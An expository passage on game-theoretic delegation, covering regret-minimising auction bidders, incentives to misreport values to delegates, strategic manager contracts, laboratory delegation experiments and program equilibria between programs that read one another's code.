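A delegate that takes part in many similar auctions can learn how to bid. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study what happens when every delegate learns by minimising regret. They cite data from large advertising auctions in which bids are largely consistent with this kind of learning.

A delegate's regret after *T* auctions is the difference between what the best fixed bid would have earned and what the delegate actually earned:

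*R = maxᵦ Σₜ [u(β, rₜ) − u(bₜ, rₜ)]*

Here *bₜ* and *rₜ* are the delegate's and the rival's bids in auction *t*, *β* is the fixed bid used for comparison, and *u* is the payoff. If a delegate earned 30 over 100 auctions and would have earned 35 by always bidding 0.6, its regret is 5, or 0.05 per auction. A delegate is regret-minimising if its regret per auction shrinks towards zero over time.

One common method, called multiplicative weights, starts with equal weight on every possible bid. After each auction, it shifts weight towards the bids that would have earned the most, then picks its next bid at random, with each bid's probability proportional to its weight. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, a delegate never bids more than the value its user reported.

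### Why learning reverses the advice

Suppose two of these delegates meet in repeated second-price auctions, with reported values of 1 and 0.5. The first soon learns to bid above 0.5, because those bids always win at a profit. From then on, the second loses whatever it bids. Since all its possible bids would have earned zero, their weights stop changing, and it keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. In the simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average, whereas the price would have been 0.5 with two honest human bidders.

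This discount gives users a reason to exaggerate. Say one user values the item at 0.4 and the other at 0.5. If both report honestly, the first user's delegate almost always loses and earns nothing. If the first user reports 1 instead, the delegate almost always wins, even though the other user values the item more. It then pays about 0.27 and earns about 0.13 per auction.

The usual argument for honesty fails here because a principal's report changes how the rival's delegate learns to bid. If the principal reports an even higher value, the rival's delegate wins fewer auctions in the early rounds, so it has less experience of high bids being profitable. The average price then falls towards 0.25, half of the rival's reported value.

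Exaggerating can also lose the user money. If the rival had reported 0.9, the average price would have been at least 0.45, and the user with a value of 0.4 would have lost money by winning. An honest report can't cause a loss, because the delegate never bids above the reported value. A user who knows little about the rival may therefore prefer to be honest.

In a first-price auction, the winner can't keep such a discount. If the winning delegate bids 0.3, the losing one would have profited from a bid of 0.31, so it learns to bid higher. The price rises to about 0.5, the losing user's reported value, above which the losing delegate can't profit. The user with the higher reported value wins and pays roughly the lower reported value, as in a second-price auction between honest bidders. Users therefore do best to report their values honestly. A user with a value of 0.4 who reported 1, for example,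 would pay about 0.5 and lose about 0.1 each time.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove the first-price result for learners that rarely choose bids that have done poorly so far, and only if the pattern of bids settles down, which does not always happen. The second-price result depends on how the delegates start. Feng and colleagues had earlier shown that if all delegates first bid at random for long enough, they learn to bid their reported values. That would remove the discount and, with it, the principal's reason to exaggerate.

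Users again have reason to misreport their values when a first-price auction sells two advertising slots at once. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, two users each value a click at 1, and the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. In equilibrium, one user reports the highest value possible and the other reports about 0.54. The auctioneer gets 11% of the total value, compared with 31% when both users are honest, and the users keep the rest. Each user would rather be the one with the high report, but if both report high values, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely matches the simulations, but Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive it from theory.

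### When a dominant move stops being best

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) shows that honesty can fail even when one move is always better than the other. The game below has the structure of the paper's example, with the row user's payoff first. The column user's payoffs in the bottom row are illustrative, since the analysis of the delegates' play depends only on the one-point gap between them.

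| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Bottom strictly dominates top for the row user, because it earns one point more against either column. If both users report their payoffs honestly, the row delegate learns to play bottom, the column delegate learns to answer with left, and the row user gets 2.

Now suppose the row user says that the top left cell is worth 5 instead of 1. In the reported game, the row delegate no longer has a dominant move. In the only equilibrium, it plays top half of the time and the column delegate plays right three quarters of the time. Regret-minimising delegates match these frequencies in the long run, even if their play keeps shifting from round to round.

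The row user's true average payoff rises to 3. Playing top half of the time lowers the payoff by half a point per round, but the column delegate now plays right three quarters of the time. This adds 1.5 points, because right is worth two points more to the row user than left in either row. Bottom is still the row delegate's better move in a single round. But the user does worse with an honest report that makes the delegate play bottom every time than with a false one, because the column delegate reacts to how often the row delegate plays bottom.

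The column user can respond with a false report too. If the row user claims an enormous value for top left and the column user claims a value just under 4, the delegates play top right nearly all the time. The users get about 3 and 4, which both prefer to the honest result. Kolumbus and Nisan explain that the row user gains the advantage of moving first and letting the other side respond. The row user gives its delegate false aims to influence the opponent's play.

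Misreporting doesn't always help both users. Kolumbus and Nisan also analyse two firms whose delegates choose how much to produce. Each firm can gain by understating its production costs, which makes its own delegate produce more and the other one cut back. In their example, a firm that does this alone earns 12.5% more than if both were honest, but when both do it, each earns 28% less. In a version of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, each user can again gain by misreporting alone. But in equilibrium their false reports cancel out, and both get exactly what they would have got by reporting honestly.

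All these calculations assume that a user can predict how the other delegate will respond. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that a player who doesn't know a regret-minimising opponent's payoffs can't always learn to steer it, even when there are only two possibilities for those payoffs. Their player chooses every move directly, so a user who can only submit one report at the start would presumably find steering even harder.

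### Targets in advertising auctions

Advertisers often give their delegates a target instead of a value. For example, an advertiser might ask for as many sales as possible at an average advertising cost of at most $20 per sale. The delegate then bids across many searches, and it can pay more than $20 for some sales if others are cheap enough.

Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, found that neither auction format guarantees that advertisers will report such constraints honestly. Their test is strict because the same targets can lead to several equilibria among the delegates. An auction passes only if the worst equilibrium after an honest report is at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after any false report. They also found that advertisers have less reason to misreport when competition is intense for every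 search.

Suppose an honest target of $20 could bring either 4 or 10 sales, depending on which equilibrium the delegates reach, and a false target of $15 could bring 3 or 8. The honest report fails the strict test because its worst outcome, 4 sales, is below the false report's best, 8. But an advertiser who expects the worst outcome from either report would still be honest, since 4 is more than 3, and so would one who expects the best, since 10 is more than 8.

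Liaw and Zhu, both at Google, propose these two weaker tests in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) and prove that second-price auctions pass both when advertisers report cost targets. The proof covers any number of advertisers if their delegates can bid differently on every search, but only two if each delegate has to bid the same multiple of its advertiser's value on every search. Liaw and Zhu consider only false targets below the true one, because a higher target could make the delegate overspend.

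Their result is reassuring for an advertiser who is consistently cautious or consistently hopeful. It doesn't rule out that an advertiser who reports honestly ends up in a bad equilibrium and would have done better with a false target. So whether honesty pays depends on the delegate as well as on the auction:

| Delegate | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **Bids the reported value** | Understating pays | Honesty is best |
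| **Minimises regret** | Honesty is best for one item, if bidding settles | Exaggerating can pay |
| **Meets a cost target** | Fails the strict test | Fails the strict test but passes both weaker ones |

### What a false report can gain

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, gives a general answer. Let *π(t)* be the action that a delegate takes after a report *t*, and let *U(m)* be the principal's true expected payoff from an action *m*, with the other principals' delegates held fixed. Some actions may be out of reach because no report leads to them. If the true value is *θ*, the most that the principal can gain by misreporting is

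*G = maxₜ U(π(t)) − U(π(θ))*.

Dube defines the delegate's within-range regret as the gap between the best action that some report can reach and the action that follows an honest report:

*W = max U(m) over all reachable m − U(π(θ))*.

The identity *G = W* follows almost directly from the definitions. The reachable actions are exactly those that some report produces, so choosing the best report is the same as choosing the best reachable action. When the delegate bids the reported value, every bid is reachable. In the first-price example, the best bid earns one quarter and the honest bid earns nothing, so *W* is one quarter. In the second-price example, *W* is zero.

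The identity is still useful because it separates how well a delegate plays from whether its principal has a reason to lie to it. A delegate that always bids 0.1 gives its principal no reason to lie, since the report doesn't affect the bid. But it earns only 0.09 in the first-price example, where a bid of 0.5 would earn 0.25. A delegate that bids half the reported value also makes honesty optimal, and it earns the full 0.25. Dube found that within-range regret was smaller than the delegate's full regret in 58% of 60,000 randomly generated games. In that 58%, the principal could recover only part of the delegate's loss, or none of it, by changing the report.

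Dube treats Kolumbus and Nisan's reversal as a case of the identity. That works only if an "action" means a whole plan for learning from a given reported value, which makes within-range regret different from the regret that the delegate minimises. In the second-price auction, the delegate of the honest user who values the item at 0.4 has almost no ordinary regret, because the rival bids above 0.4 and winning would cost more than the item is worth. But its within-range regret is about 0.13 per auction, because the rival's delegate would have bid less if the user had reported a value of 1. Users could therefore gain by lying to a delegate even if its supplier truthfully advertised that it minimises regret.

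The identity assumes that each report leads to one expected payoff, but a cost target can lead to several equilibria. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute over advertising targets, because someone still has to decide which equilibria to compare.

Principals in bargaining have a reason to lie to delegates that they know will leak their limits. In the earlier printer sale, the seller would accept $50 and the buyer would pay up to $90. If the delegate always reveals the limit it was given and the buyer offers exactly that, as in Liu's benchmark, an honest seller gets only $50, while a seller who reports a limit of $70 gets $70. If the delegate kept the limit secret, the same false report could lose a profitable deal with a buyer who would pay at most $65. A delegate that keeps the limit secret is a better remedy than lying.

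### A cap that rewards exaggeration

A platform may limit what delegates can do, for instance to stop them from bidding recklessly. Suppose a rule caps bids at 40% of the reported value, but the best bid is 50% of the true value. A principal whose true value is 100 gets a bid of 40 by reporting honestly, but can get the best bid of 50 by reporting 125.

Dube proves that no constraint can have all three of the following properties when there is a single best action:

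- It is binding, meaning that an honest report no longer leads to the best action.
- It keeps honesty optimal.
- It preserves capability, meaning that some report still leads to the best action.

The 40% rule is binding and preserves capability, so an honest report can't be optimal. When the best action is still reachable, an honest report is optimal only if it leads to that action, and in that case the rule wouldn't be binding.

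The theorem doesn't measure how much a principal gains from a false report. In the auction against a rival who bids uniformly from 0 to 1, a principal with a value of 1 earns 0.24 with the capped bid and 0.25 with the best one. Exaggeration raises earnings by only about 4%, so many principals might not bother. The rule reduces earnings only for principals who are honest or don't know about the cap.

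### Tests on language models

Dube tested this on 25 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in July 2026. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The client's true value ranged from 100 to 300, and the best bid was always half of it. Dube instructed each model to maximise the client's expected surplus, which is value minus price, multiplied by the chance of winning.

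Dube then reduced the model's bids without telling it. Bids up to 40 stayed the same, but only 40% of any amount above 40 counted. When the client honestly reported a true value of 200, a typical model bid 100, which counted as 64. The client's expected surplus was 29.0, compared with the best possible 33.3. Reporting a value of 375 instead recovered almost all of the difference.

With every model, the client could gain by exaggerating. The best false report was 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value, and the average gain from it ranged from 2.2 to 5.8 units, compared with an average best possible surplus of 37.5 units. When Dube switched five of the models to a second-price auction, where honesty would have been best without the cap, the best report was still 1.54 times the true value on average.

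However, much of this result is arithmetic. Seventeen models bid exactly half of the reported value, up to the maximum of 300, so they all had the same within-range regret of 5.79, and the formula for the cap determined the rest. The experiment shows that most models can solve a simple auction, but the reason to exaggerate comes from a cap that Dube imposed. Some small models had lower figures because they bid inaccurately, and honesty did not serve their clients better.

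In a follow-up test, Dube gave five models a menu of allowed bids, equal to a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the reported value. Four chose half, so their clients had no reason to misreport, but the older GPT-4o chose three quarters. In another test, Dube told the models the formula for the original cap and asked them to allow for it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected, and their clients could gain more by misreporting than when the models didn't know about the cap. Telling a delegate about a constraint therefore helps only if the delegate can work out the right response.

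A constraint that keeps clients honest may also leave them worse off. When Dube applied a hard ceiling of 40 to the same bids, no client could gain by misreporting to any of the 25 models, but clients lost an average of 16.2 units, or 43% of the best possible surplus. Under the softer cap, clients of the seventeen typical models had a reason to lie, but they lost only about 16% by being honest, so even honest clients did better than under the hard ceiling.

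The experiment used one rival whose bids never responded to the delegate, so it could not produce the kind of gain that Kolumbus and Nisan found. It also involved no human principals. Dube found the best false report by trying 25 reports for each model and scoring them with the client's true payoffs. A client who didn't know the formula for the cap would have to find that report by trial and error, and might easily exaggerate too much.

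## Can it pay to appoint a delegate whose aims differ from one's own?

In Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a user could gain by giving its own delegate false aims, because the rival's delegate then played differently. A principal can also influence the other side openly, by appointing a delegate whose aims really do differ from its own and making sure the other side knows. For example, a landlord who hates arguments might leave rent negotiations to someone who enjoys them. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining, described the idea in 1960. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, quote his remark that "it may also be rational for a rational player to select irrational agents".

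Economists later applied the idea to firms that reward their managers for sales as well as profit. Vickers published an early analysis in 1985, though Polo and Tedeschi call it largely qualitative in their paper *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*. In 1987, Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas, in a separate paper, worked out when owners who care only about profit would want managers who care about something else.

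### An aggressive manager in a two-firm market

Suppose two firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make. The margin on each unit (its price minus the cost of making it) is 30 minus the firms' total output, so a firm that makes *q* units while its rival makes *r* earns *q*(30 − *q* − *r*).

If the owners run the firms themselves, each firm's best output is (30 − *r*)/2. The two outputs are best replies to each other only when both firms make 10. The margin is then 10, and each firm earns 100.

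If the first owner hires a manager who maximises the firm's profit plus a bonus of *k* for every unit sold, the manager acts as if the margin were *k* higher and makes (30 + *k* − *r*)/2 units. The owner can lower the manager's fixed salary enough to offset the bonus. Fershtman and Judd's managers maximise a mixture of profit and sales revenue, which has the same effect. If a unit costs 20 to make, a manager who gives profit a weight of 70% and revenue 30% behaves like one with a bonus of 6 per unit.

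The second firm still maximises profit, and it knows about the bonus. The best replies now meet where the first firm makes 10 + 2*k*/3 and the second makes 10 − *k*/3. The margin is also 10 − *k*/3, so the first owner earns

*(10 + 2k/3)(10 − k/3)*,

which is highest when *k* is 7.5. The first firm then makes 15 units and the second makes 7.5. The margin is 7.5, and the profits are 112.5 and 56.25.

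The first owner gains only because the second firm produces less. If the second firm had kept making 10, an output of 15 would have cut the margin to 5 and the first firm's profit to 75. But the second firm cuts its output by 2.5, which raises the margin by the same amount and earns the first firm another 37.5 on its 15 units.

The owner couldn't get the same result just by promising to make 15. If the second firm believed the promise and made 7.5, the owner would do better to make 11.25 and earn about 126.6. The second firm would expect this and ignore the promise. But a manager with a bonus of 7.5 prefers to make 15 when the second firm makes 7.5.

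The second owner can hire an aggressive manager too. Each owner's best bonus is a quarter of the difference between 30 and the other's bonus, so it is 7.5 against a rival who pays none and 6 against a rival who pays 6. When both pay 6, each firm makes 12, the margin falls to 6, and each earns 72. The table gives the profits for bonuses of 0 and 6, with the row owner's first:

| | Other owner: no bonus | Other owner: bonus of 6 |
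|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **Bonus of 6** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which paying the bonus is defecting. The firms' customers gain when both owners pay it, because they get 24 units instead of 20 and pay 4 less per unit.

### When a gentle delegate does better

Aggression is profitable in this market because a firm that expects its rival to produce more does best to produce less. When firms instead set prices for products that are similar but not identical, a firm can charge more if its rival does. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then want managers who keep prices high, and that both firms earn more than they would without delegates.

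In the game behind Potters and Yang's experiment, both firms can earn more by appointing delegates who also care about the rival's earnings. Each firm's sales equal 8 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the rival's price, and production costs nothing. Without delegates, each firm charges 6.67 and earns 44.4. If each firm can choose how much its delegate cares about the rival's earnings, in equilibrium the delegate gives 60% weight to its own firm's earnings and 40% to the rival's. Both firms then charge 12 and earn 67.2. Fershtman and Judd warned that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it makes collusion easier. In their own price-setting model, owners penalise managers for sales instead.

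The equilibrium bonus in the quantity game also depends on the number of firms, *n*. It equals 30(*n* − 1)/(*n*² + 1), which is 6 with two firms, about 2.7 with ten and about 0.3 with a hundred. A monopolist pays no bonus because it has no rival to influence.

Fershtman and Judd note that instead of using a bonus to create the aims it wants, an owner can hire people already known for a certain tendency, such as advertising aggressively. Picking a language model for its tendencies is closer to this kind of hiring than to offering a bonus. The principal would first have to know whether its rivals will retreat from an aggressive delegate or copy it.

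### Contracts that depend on the rival's results

Owners could avoid this trap with a richer contract. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) proves that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies remain best replies at every later stage, including stages that play never reaches. For the two owners, one such outcome is for each firm to produce 7.5 units and earn 112.5, since 225 is the most they can earn together.

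Polo and Tedeschi extend the result to every outcome that gives each principal at least what it could secure on its own. In the two-firm market, owners achieve this with relative-performance contracts, which tie a manager's pay to the rival's profit as well as the firm's own. A sales bonus raises a manager's output by the same amount whatever the rival does, so the manager still cuts output by half a unit for each extra unit the rival makes. Tying pay to the rival's profit lets the owner change that response too.

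Suppose the second firm's manager always matches the first firm's output. Because each unit the first firm adds leads the rival to add one too, the first owner earns *q*(30 − 2*q*) from making *q* units, and earns the most at 7.5. A manager will match the rival's output if their pay rises with the firm's profit, minus 30 for each unit it makes, minus three times the rival's profit. This contract removes the other owner's reason to expand, even though it looks hostile. Two managers who matched each other could end up at any output, so the contracts also need a small extra term that makes each manager produce slightly more than the other whenever the other departs from 7.5. The only outputs consistent with both contracts are then 7.5 each.

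This flexibility makes the theory much worse at predicting what owners will do. Polo and Tedeschi point out that Fershtman and Judd reached a single answer only by severely restricting the contracts. An even simpler contract can restore the ordinary outcome. If the second owner orders its manager to make 10 whatever happens, the first owner gains nothing from an aggressive manager and does best to make 10 as well. Fershtman and Judd accept this but argue that owners who are unsure about demand will want managers who can adapt. A delegate that adapts to the market can also adapt to a rival's threats, so a rival can pressure it more easily than one that always makes 10.

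### What if the other side can't see the contract?

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, raised the main objection to this theory, which is that a contract the other side can't see does not work as a commitment if everyone knows that the principal could get the delegate to act just as the principal would. In the two-firm market, a rival that can't see the bonus has no reason to make less than 10. If a secret bonus led the manager to make 15, the owner would then earn only 75 instead of 100. The owner therefore pays no bonus, and the rival, expecting this, makes 10.

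A visible contract has the same weakness if the owner can secretly rewrite it. An owner could announce a bonus of 7.5, wait for the rival to settle on 7.5 units, and then privately tell the manager to make 11.25 units. A rival that expects this will ignore the announcement.

Katz also found an exception. Contract terms that owners include for ordinary reasons, such as motivating a manager or sharing risk, can commit the manager as a side effect. Software needs no pay or motivation, so this seems less likely to help its principal. But a well-known tendency of a model might have the same effect. If a firm buys a delegate because it is cheap, and everyone knows that it haggles stubbornly, opponents may expect stubbornness without seeing the firm's prompt. This would work only if a prompt couldn't easily make the delegate give in.

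*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which delegation helps even though nobody can observe it and the players could have played for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation.

In the quantity game, even a chance of being observed can help. Suppose the first owner uses a program with a fixed output. With probability *p*, the rival sees this output before choosing its own; otherwise it has to guess. In equilibrium the program produces 30/(3 − *p*) units. If the chance of being seen is 50%, the program produces 12 units, the rival produces 9, and the owner earns 108. The owner's gain is then nearly two thirds of what it would be if the rival always saw the program's output.

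Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that the other side can sometimes infer the terms of a contract it can't see from the fact that a delegate was hired. In their example, a proposer can offer a responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. A responder who plays in person accepts either offer, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose the responder can instead pay a total of $1 to hire a delegate. The proposer sees the delegate but doesn't know whether its contract rewards it for accepting everything or for refusing the low offer. The responder wouldn't pay for a delegate who accepts everything, since the responder could do that for free. The proposer should therefore conclude that the delegate will refuse the low offer, and offer $5, which leaves the responder with $4 after the fee.

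The argument relies on the proposer reasoning this way. There is also an equilibrium in which the responder never hires a delegate because the proposer would assume that an unexpected delegate is weak. Koçkesen and Ok consider that belief unreasonable, since hiring a delegate takes time and effort and people rarely do it by mistake. Their reasoning doesn't carry over to software delegates, because many people use them just to save time, so meeting one reveals little about its instructions.

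Polo and Tedeschi show that every outcome the principals could reach with unchangeable contracts can survive secret renegotiation if some of the money in any secret side payment is wasted and the waste grows with the payment. The original contract pays the delegate less after any departure from the agreed action, so the principal would have to compensate the delegate for changing course. Even a very small waste is enough to make this unattractive. But a principal doesn't have to compensate a program for a changed setting, so the result offers little help with software unless changing the program is difficult or expensive for some other reason.

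### Laboratory tests

Experiments with human delegates suggest that the other side often doesn't respond as the theory predicts. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students play the quantity game with all the numbers doubled, so that the margin was 60 minus total output. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added the equilibrium sales bonus. Both managers saw the contracts before choosing their outputs.

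The theory predicts that owners will always choose the bonus. They did so in only 17.8% of cases when the same two firms met throughout, 16.1% when firms changed opponents after every four rounds of production, and 26.7% when they changed opponents after every round. When firms changed opponents after every four rounds, no owner chose the bonus in any of the last five contract rounds.

Cooperation between the owners could explain part of this, but the managers' behaviour seems to explain more. When only one manager had a bonus, the other produced 20.6 to 23.0 on average, above the 16 that theory predicts. The managers with the bonus produced 23.9 to 26.3, below the predicted 28. In the markets with fixed opponents, an aggressive owner facing an ordinary one earned an average of 293 points, far below the predicted 450 or so and below the 400 predicted for each owner when both are ordinary.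 Given how the managers behaved, the profit-only contract was the better choice whatever the other owner did. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked falling behind and were willing to punish an aggressive rival at their own expense.

Later results fit the theory better. Potters and Yang ran a similar test with 180 people, in which principals could choose how heavily their delegates weighed each side's payoff. In the version where firms retreat from an aggressive rival, principals made their delegates competitive in 73.6% of cases. The two weights summed to 1. The average weight on the delegate's own principal was 1.38, close to the predicted 1.4, and the average weight on the rival was −0.38. Choices varied widely, however, and the most common was the maximum of 2, which made a delegate count its own principal's payoff twice and subtract the rival's.

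In theory, principals in the price-setting version should have made their delegates cooperative, but they made them competitive about 60% of the time. The delegates were already more cooperative than their incentives implied, so principals had less to gain from making them more cooperative.

Potters and Yang also cite a study of executive pay by Bloomfield (2018), which supports the idea that visibility matters. In concentrated industries where firms compete on quantity, pay tied to revenue became more common only after firms had to disclose how they paid their executives.

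Bargaining experiments have also found that a delegate can help without committing the principal to anything. In *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001), proposers in the ultimatum game got a larger share when they used such a delegate. One possible reason, Huck and colleagues note, is that responders hesitate to refuse a bad offer when this would also hurt the delegate. If so, the advantage might disappear with software, which loses nothing when a deal fails.

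Responders who used a delegate that the proposer couldn't observe got less, because proposers expected delegates to accept lower offers. De Melo and colleagues similarly found that people offered less to someone represented by a software program. A responder who sends a tough delegate but can't prove that it is tough may therefore do worse than one who answers in person.

### What the other side would need to know

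In Fershtman and Judd's model, the managers know each other's contracts before they act. A software delegate can work as a commitment in the same way only if whoever chooses the other side's move knows, in time to change it, how the delegate will respond. Two principals who start fixed programs at the same moment can't influence each other, even if they publish the programs afterwards.

To convince an opponent of how a simple program will act, a principal only has to reveal its rule and prove that this rule is the one running. An opponent learns much less from a language model's prompt, because the same words can lead to different behaviour with another model or even in another run. The opponent would need evidence of how the delegate has behaved, especially when it received the low offers that the principal hopes to deter, and some assurance that the same model, prompt and settings are still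 in use. Every principal would like its delegate to seem tough, so an opponent has little reason to believe an unverified claim of toughness. Programs that can read one another's code could check some of this directly.

Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom change their managers' contracts, and suggest that managers would learn one another's true incentives by dealing with each other repeatedly. A software delegate may handle thousands of deals, so opponents have many chances to learn how it behaves. But its supplier can update it overnight, and its past behavior may then mislead them.

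### The power to override

Even a fully visible delegate commits its principal only if the principal can't override it. In the quantity game, an owner who can still lower the program's output at the last moment is in the same position as one who can secretly rewrite a manager's contract. The rival therefore has no reason to cut its own output, and both firms go back to producing 10.

*Commitments with Third Parties* shows that a principal can gain from an observable, irrevocable contract with a delegate only if the principal stops communicating with the delegate or prevents the delegate from communicating with the opponent. If all three can keep talking, they can renegotiate everything, and the principal can't do better than by negotiating alone. A company that says its delegate won't compromise but lists a manager to contact about refused offers may therefore have committed to very little.

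However, principals have good reasons to stay in touch with their delegates, and a firm limit can make negotiations fail. *Quoine v B2C2* showed what a program can do when nobody is watching it, though in that case its owner received a windfall. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), Schotter and colleagues found that 6% of negotiations failed when people bargained face to face, but about 15% failed when one side instructed an agent once beforehand, mainly because of the limit the principal had set. When principals could consult their agents four times, the side with an agent also won a larger share. The consultations may simply have led to better instructions, but they show that principals lose something by giving up contact.

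The type of override also matters. In the ten-unit game, the rule fails if the principal can accept an offer the program refused. But a power to block deals the program has accepted would not weaken the rule, because the principal would never want to block an offer of 4 and get nothing. In the quantity game, a switch that shuts down production would also preserve the threat, since the owner would rather earn 112.5 than nothing, but a dial that lowers output would destroy it. A principal could therefore keep an emergency stop without giving up the commitment, provided that the principal can't then take over by hand or start a softer program before the game ends.

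## What changes when the programs can read one another?

A delegate's rule influences the other side only if the other side knows the rule. Programs can meet this condition in a way human delegates can't, because one program can read another's text before acting. Tennenholtz takes this idea from von Neumann, who explained that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

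In Tennenholtz's setting, each principal submits a program to a computer. Every program can read the text of the others, and the computer runs them all to determine each one's action. The programs play the underlying game only once. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the principals choose which programs to submit.

### Cooperating only with a copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. The payoffs from the earlier example are 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 4 for the defector and 0 for the other. Two principals who submit this program therefore earn 3 each. If one submits a program with any other text, the other's program defects, and the one who switched earns 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither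 principal can therefore gain by switching.

Defecting still earns one point more than cooperating against any given move. But a principal can no longer change its own move without also changing the other side's, because a program that acts differently has a different text, and the other program reads that text.

The same method supports many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, produces them. They are individually rational if every player gets at least its threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the proof, all the principals submit the same program, which lists each player's agreed strategy and the punishment the others will carry out if that player's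 program is different.

In the prisoner's dilemma the threat point is 1, so program equilibria include some very unequal outcomes. For example, one side might always cooperate while the other cooperates half of the time. The first side then earns 1.5 on average and the second earns 3.5. The first side still has no reason to switch programs, because any other program would earn it at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since the best response to a program that always defects is to defect. Readable programs can therefore enforce a deal, as observable contracts can with human delegates, but they don't determine which deal the principals will reach.

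The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) also cites McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) for games in which players submit programs. Howard wrote a program in BASIC that prints "Same Program" when it receives its own text and "Different Program" otherwise.

### One extra space

Howard noticed that adding a few spaces to a program changes its text but usually not what it does. Two copy-matching programs that differ by a single space therefore defect against each other. Principals who write their programs separately will hardly ever produce identical texts, so to cooperate they would have to agree on the exact wording beforehand.

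Comparing what the programs do instead of how they are written would be an obvious remedy, but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* that no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way. They instead restrict programs to simple decision trees whose conditions can refer to the other side's behaviour, such as "cooperate if the other program cooperates". Their approach is based on model checking, which automatically tests whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. Programs with different texts can then cooperate.

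Such conditions can be circular. If each program cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the programs. Van der Hoek and colleagues accept an outcome only if every decision in it follows from the conditions in the programs, and they identify a case in which exactly one outcome qualifies. In general, even determining whether any outcome qualifies is computationally hard.

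### Programs that look for a proof

A program can also try to prove what the other one will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) gives a general framework for such programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies versions that search only for proofs up to a certain length. Its main example is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

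When two copies meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular too, but if there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A version of his theorem for proofs of limited length implies that the two copies find the proof and cooperate if the limit is high enough.

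A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect, does surprisingly badly. Duclaux and colleagues prove that it cooperates with the cautious program, which defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and the proof system treats the two words alike, so the programs must choose opposite actions. The cautious program can't be the one that cooperates, because then the trusting program would have exploited it. By the same symmetry, two copies of the trusting program defect against each other.

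Duclaux and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to confirm how these programs behave, but they didn't run the programs, because searching through all possible proofs would take far too much computation. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

### Programs that run each other

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a much simpler program. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other side.

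If two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. The chain ends when a simulated program cooperates immediately. Every program further up then copies that move, so both sides cooperate. The chain is 1/*e* runs long on average, or ten runs when *e* is 0.1. The two programs can have different texts and different values of *e*.

A program that always defects gets 4 if Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and 1 otherwise, so its average payoff is

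*4e + (1 − e) = 1 + 3e*.

When *e* is below two thirds, this is less than the 3 points from cooperating. With *e* at 0.1, for example, the defector gets 1.3. For the same values of *e*, defecting some of the time also scores less than always cooperating, because a program that cooperates with probability *q* gets *1 + 3e + (2 − 3e)q*, which rises with *q*.

A smaller *e* also makes Oesterheld's program lose less to programs that always defect, against which it earns 1 − *e*, but lengthens the simulations.

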